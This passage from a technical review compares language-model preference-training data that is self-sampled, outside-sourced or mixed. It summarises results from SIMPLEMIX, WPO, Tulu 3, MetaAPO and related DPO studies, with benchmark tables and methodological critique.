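| Fix a bug | Outside–self | Self–self | Outside–outside | Self–self |
| Describe an imaginary city | Self–outside | Outside–outside | Outside–outside | Self–self |
| Recommend a film | Outside–self | Outside–outside | Outside–outside | Self–self |

Half of the responses come from the model whether the data is mixed within pairs, between pairs, or over time, but DPO gets different comparisons. Mixing within pairs compares the model's answers with answers from people or other models, while mixing between pairs compares the model's answers only with each other. When data is mixed over time, the model samples its round 2 responses after round 1 has changed it.

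Mixing within pairs also makes the authorship shortcut possible. Suppose the model's own response wins a fraction $p$ of the comparisons. If the model learns only to tell its own responses from outside ones, the lowest DPO loss it can reach is

$$-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p).$$

This is 0.69 at $p = 0.5$, the same as before training, so the shortcut does not lower it. It falls to 0.61 at $p = 0.7$, 0.33 at $p = 0.9$ and 0 when one source always wins.

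An ablation in *AIR* fits this calculation. Its best results came from mixed pairs labeled by an annotator model, which beat outside–outside pairs by 1.4 points and self–self pairs by 2.6. The researchers then kept the half-and-half composition but always put the model's own responses on one side. The average over three benchmarks fell from 29.4 to 23.4 when the model's responses were always chosen, and to 15.9 when they were always rejected. Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the model before preference training, scored 16.9. Bad labels are unlikely to explain the drop, because the annotator gave the chosen responses high scores and the rejected ones low scores.

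### SIMPLEMIX

Li and Khashabi's method, SIMPLEMIX, mixes between pairs by running ordinary DPO on equal numbers of self–self and outside–outside pairs. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tülu-3-8B-SFT, taking prompts and outside responses from two public datasets, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. For the self–self pairs, they sampled several responses per prompt at temperature 0.7 and used a 27-billion-parameter reward model to pick the best and worst. They used the same reward model to label the outside pairs. Training ran for one epoch on the same number of pairs for every method.

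They first compared the two unmixed datasets by task, using GPT-4o-mini to sort the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2 into 16 categories. With Llama, self–self pairs gave a higher win rate than outside–outside pairs on mathematics (by 5.7 points) and coding (7.0), but a lower one on creative writing (2.9) and personal recommendations (3.3). The advantage on mathematics and coding did not grow with response length, so length doesn't seem to explain it. The pattern is plausible, but none of the four differences is convincing alone, because an average category has only 50 prompts, which gives each win rate a standard error of up to about 6 points.

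The evidence for mixing is stronger. The table gives length-controlled win rates on all of AlpacaEval 2. HyPO adds a KL penalty to DPO on outside pairs. DPO-Mix-P samples from two distributions, one halfway between the SFT model and the current policy and one that exaggerates the difference between them. It uses no outside responses.

| Method | Tülu, UltraFeedback | Tülu, HelpSteer2 | Llama, UltraFeedback | Llama, HelpSteer2 |
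|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 8.5% | 8.5% | 24.4% | 24.4% |
| Outside–outside | 14.2% | 14.7% | 27.9% | 24.8% |
| Self–self | 15.2% | 15.3% | 27.3% | 25.1% |
| HyPO | 18.1% | 18.2% | 27.9% | 27.2% |
| DPO-Mix-P | 17.3% | 17.8% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| SIMPLEMIX | 20.6% | 21.1% | 29.4% | 29.1% |

SIMPLEMIX came first in all four settings. The paper's abstract reports average gains of 6.03 points over the single sources and 3.05 over the more complex hybrids, but those averages are only for the Tülu model. For Llama, the average gains are 3.0 and 1.8 points.

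SIMPLEMIX also had the highest average on eight other benchmarks in every setting. With Tülu and UltraFeedback, it scored 61.1, compared with 60.0 for outside–outside pairs and 59.7 for self–self pairs. About half of that lead came from MMLU, where training on either source alone lowered the model's score by about 5 points and training on the mixture barely lowered it.

Li and Khashabi then varied the share of self–self pairs while keeping the total fixed. Equal shares gave the highest win rate for both models.

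The gain may come from the greater variety of outside responses. To test whether variety alone would help, the researchers made Llama's own samples more varied. Sampling at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3 gave win rates of 26.9%, 26.8% and 26.2%, and asking the model for an answer unlike its previous ones gave 21.4%. The more varied samples also had lower reward scores, so variety didn't make up for the loss of quality.

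The filtering results also suggested that response quality was a better guide for choosing outside pairs than resemblance to the model's own output. The experiments kept between 10% and 50% of the UltraFeedback pairs, ranked by total reward, by likelihood under the SFT model, by the reward gap between the two responses or by how dissimilar the two responses were. Ranking by total reward worked best at every size except 50%. Mixing the top 40% by reward with an equal number of self–self pairs worked better than the unfiltered mixture.

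### Outside pairs first, self-sampled pairs second

Sun and colleagues mixed the two kinds of data across training rounds. They gave each model two rounds of DPO, each using either outside–outside or self–self pairs, and tried all four possible sequences. Each round used UltraFeedback prompts, and PairRM, a small preference model, labelled every pair. The checkpoint at the start of a round generated the self-sampled responses and served as the reference policy.

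The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The Llama model had already been through preference training, whereas Zephyr (a version of Mistral-7B) and Phi-2 had received only SFT.

| Round 1 | Round 2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Outside | – | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Self | – | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Outside | Outside | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
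| Outside | Self | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Self | Outside | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Self | Self | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

After one round, self-sampled pairs raised Llama's win rate three times as much as outside pairs did, but raised Zephyr's less than half as much. Llama did best with self-sampled pairs in both rounds. Zephyr did best with outside pairs followed by self-sampled ones, and its win rate was 11 points lower when that order was reversed. Phi-2's win rates have standard errors of about 0.8 points, so its ranking is less certain.

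Sun and colleagues explain these results by proposing two stages of preference training. In the *preference injection* stage, the model rarely writes responses that the judge would reward, and it learns more from varied outside pairs. In the *preference fine-tuning* stage, it already writes fairly good responses, and the quality of the pairs matters more. By this account, Llama began in the fine-tuning stage, Zephyr reached it after a round on outside pairs, and Phi-2 never left the injection stage.

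They also propose a test for the boundary. For each prompt, the preference model compares each of two responses from the model being trained with each of two from the outside dataset. If the outside responses win more often, the model should train on outside pairs; otherwise, it should train on self-sampled ones. With 2,000 prompts, the test takes about 3% as much compute as one epoch of training.

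Llama's own responses won 62% of these comparisons before training. Zephyr's won 40% before training and 66% after a round of training on outside pairs. (The paper's formula for this score gives the share won by the outside responses, but its algorithm and conclusions only make sense if the score is the share won by the model's own responses.) Across five models with three starting points each, the test picked the better source in 14 of 15 cases. Some of those cases were close. For Pythia-6.9B, the two sources never differed by more than 0.6 points.

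The test failed for Zephyr after a round of training on self-sampled pairs. Zephyr's responses won 58% of the comparisons, yet further training on outside pairs improved it by 8.5 points, compared with 5.5 for self-sampled pairs. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the quality of Zephyr's responses, which won only 46% of comparisons with GPT-4-turbo as the judge. But that check used the better of the two outside responses for each prompt, which made it harder to win than the original test, so the lower win rate doesn't fully explain the failure.

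Sun and colleagues also tested whether the source of the responses itself matters by training Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3. These responses were off-policy for Zephyr and of higher quality than UltraFeedback's.

| Gain in Zephyr's win rate | UltraFeedback pairs | Llama-3's pairs | Own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting from SFT | +12.7 | +5.4 | +5.6 |
| After a round on UltraFeedback | +3.0 | +8.6 | +12.5 |

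Llama-3's pairs gave results similar to those from Zephyr's own, so a large part of the effect must come from something other than which model wrote the responses. Sun and colleagues attribute the first row to the greater diversity of UltraFeedback. However, they measure diversity by the difference in log-probability between the chosen and rejected responses, which is closer to contrast. Two samples from one model also tend to be closer in quality than responses from two different models, so the result may show that an untrained model needs clear contrasts. In the second row, Zephyr's own pairs beat Llama-3's by 4 points, so self-sampling may still have some benefit.

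The best order may also depend on the loss. With SLiC-HF, another preference loss, following a round on outside pairs with a round on self-sampled pairs cut Llama's win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%.

### WPO's hybrid data

The largest reported gains from mixing are in *WPO*, which tested ordinary DPO on a hybrid dataset as well as on UltraFeedback.

| Model | Before DPO | Outside pairs | Hybrid pairs |
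|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 9.5% | 20.6% | 37.9% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 26.0% | 28.2% | 44.2% |

These length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 don't isolate the effect of mixing. For each prompt, the researchers sampled five responses from the model and added one from GPT-4-turbo. GPT-4-turbo then scored all six. A response with 5 or 6 points became the chosen response, and a random response with a lower score became the rejected one. The hybrid set therefore differed from UltraFeedback in its annotator and scoring method, and it contained answers from a newer and stronger outside model. It also left out prompts where no response scored high enough.

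Training on GPT-4-turbo's answers and preferences should also help on AlpacaEval 2 in particular, because the benchmark compares each model's answers with GPT-4-turbo's and uses a version of GPT-4-turbo as the judge. On MT-bench, which has 80 questions and a different GPT-4 judge, hybrid data barely changed the average score, which went from 7.36 to 7.14 for Mistral and from 8.10 to 8.16 for Llama. The researchers consider that score too coarse to separate good models, but a real gain of 16 or 17 points in win rate should probably have shown up in it to some degree.

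With WPO's weighted loss, the hybrid set also beat purely self-sampled pairs for both models. This is better evidence that adding good outside answers to a model's own samples helps.

### Recipes for open models

*Tulu 3* (2024) documents one of the first large open recipes that included self-sampled responses. GPT-4o rated four responses to each prompt. The highest-rated response was chosen, and a random lower-rated one was rejected. The pairs that the paper calls on-policy contain one response from the Tülu SFT model and one from another model, so they mix on-policy and off-policy responses within a pair. Adding them to pairs in which both responses came from other models improved the average benchmark score. In the final mixture for the 8-billion-parameter model, the dataset labelled on-policy has 19,444 of the 271,409 pairs, or 7%.

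The Tülu paper also found that new prompts helped more than new pairings of existing responses. Expanding UltraFeedback from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by recombining the responses to the same prompts did not improve average performance. Adding self-sampled pairs to prompts already in the dataset may therefore help less than the number of new pairs suggests.

Tülu's mixture has held up well against other public datasets. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared five public datasets using the same training settings. On a Llama model, the Tülu data gave an overall average of 54.0 and UltraFeedback gave 51.4. On a Qwen model, the averages were 59.6 and 58.4. The self-sampled responses in the Tülu data came from Llama-based models and were off-policy for Qwen, so self-sampling can't explain the Tülu data's advantage on Qwen.

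Djuhera and colleagues also checked the labels with a separate reward model. In four of the datasets, the model agreed with the recorded preference in only 70–80% of pairs. They filtered all five datasets by prompt quality and reward score, then combined what was left. The combined dataset was 30% smaller than the Tülu data and led to better scores on key benchmarks.

The newer recipe in *Olmo 3* (2025) uses outside–outside pairs, in which neither response comes from the model being trained. It applies the delta learning hypothesis to completions that were no longer useful training examples by themselves. Pairing them with much worse completions made them useful again. The recipe needs no judge, because the response from the better generator is labeled as preferred.

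Preference data from a single pair of generators may not suit every model. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compared datasets of this kind with the preference mixture designed for OLMo 2 1B. On Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, the mixture raised the average score on seven benchmarks by 3.2 points, while five single-pair datasets raised it by 0.6 on average. Data from the 32-billion- and 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 models added only 0.2 points on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct and 0.3 on Gemma-2-2B, where the mixture added 3.8. More than 40% of the mixture's gain on each model came from IFEval. The mixture was not designed for either model, so its benefit probably came from the range of its data rather than from self-sampling.

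### Choosing the source for each prompt

SIMPLEMIX uses the same proportions throughout training, but a model may have learned some outside pairs and not others. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling*, adjust the mixture for each prompt with a method called MetaAPO. For every outside pair in UltraFeedback, a small network takes the score

$$\ell = \log \sigma\big(\hat r(y^+) - \hat r(y^-)\big)$$

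and turns it into a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. With probability $1-w$, the model then writes eight new responses, and a reward model picks the best and worst. The outside pair gets weight $w$ in the loss and the new pair gets $1-w$. If $w = 0.3$, for instance, there is a 70% chance of sampling, and the new pair gets 70% of the weight. Prompts without new responses drop out of that round.

Every eight steps, the small network is trained to put more weight on the pair with the higher $\ell$. Yang and colleagues interpret a higher score for the new pair as a sign that sampling is worthwhile. But $\ell$ is the negative DPO loss, so a higher score also means the policy already ranks the pair well and has less to learn from it. The evidence for the method is therefore its results rather than this argument.

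The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B after SFT. Arena-Hard tests models on difficult user requests. The last column compares the number of new responses to that of ordinary online DPO, which samples for every prompt.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | New responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on outside pairs | 25.2% | 28.9% | 0% |
| Online DPO | 40.0% | 38.0% | 100% |
| MetaAPO | 43.2% | 43.9% | 58% |
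| Sampling for a random half of prompts | 38.5% | 37.3% | 50% |
| Sampling when the score is below a threshold | 42.9% | 40.7% | 53% |
| Sampling for all prompts | 42.0% | 40.2% | 100% |
| Equal weights for both pairs | 37.7% | 39.2% | 67% |

MetaAPO beat online DPO using a little over half as many new responses. On Qwen2.5-7B, it led by 1.0 point on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.7 on Arena-Hard. A fixed threshold did almost as well on AlpacaEval 2, so sampling where the model fits the off-policy pair badly provides much of the benefit, and this kind of sampling doesn't require a learned network.

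Weighting on-policy and off-policy data equally did worse than online DPO on AlpacaEval 2, although SIMPLEMIX worked best with equal shares. In most of Li and Khashabi's SIMPLEMIX experiments, the two sources were almost equally effective alone, whereas here self-sampled pairs led outside ones by 15 points. An even split makes less sense when one source is much better.

### When has each mixture won?

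Model strength and the quality of outside data matter mainly relative to each other. *WPO* found that outside pairs worked slightly better than self-sampled ones for Mistral, while the reverse was true for Llama-3. Sun and colleagues found the same in the first round with nearly the same two models, so the studies confirm each other but provide little evidence about other models. Tülu's results extend the pattern to a larger model. Replacing UltraFeedback with the Tülu mixture gained 1.8 points for the 8B model and 3.3 for the 70B model, and the researchers suspect that most of UltraFeedback's responses came from models weaker than the 70B one. Similarly, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* found that adding self-sampled responses helped more when the original outside data were good.

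The stage of training matters because the model's responses can improve relative to the outside ones. Zephyr did best with outside pairs first and self-sampled pairs second, since its responses started out worse than the outside data and became better. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was already better than the outside data, so the outside round wasted half of its training. If the outside responses remain far better than the model's, there is less reason to switch to self-sampled pairs. According to coverage theory, a model that almost never writes an informative response also needs outside data to get started.

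The best mix also seems to depend on the task, though the evidence for this is less clear. Self–self pairs did better on mathematics and coding in SIMPLEMIX, and they came first in Yan and colleagues' mathematics experiment. Yet in the code experiments, smaller models' mistakes made better rejected responses than the student's own. So on tasks with checkable answers, self-sampled data may be better only when both responses come from the model, not when just the rejected one does. For open-ended requests, the evidence for outside–outside pairs consists of small differences on a few dozen prompts, while a mixture is supported by results from the whole benchmark and two models.
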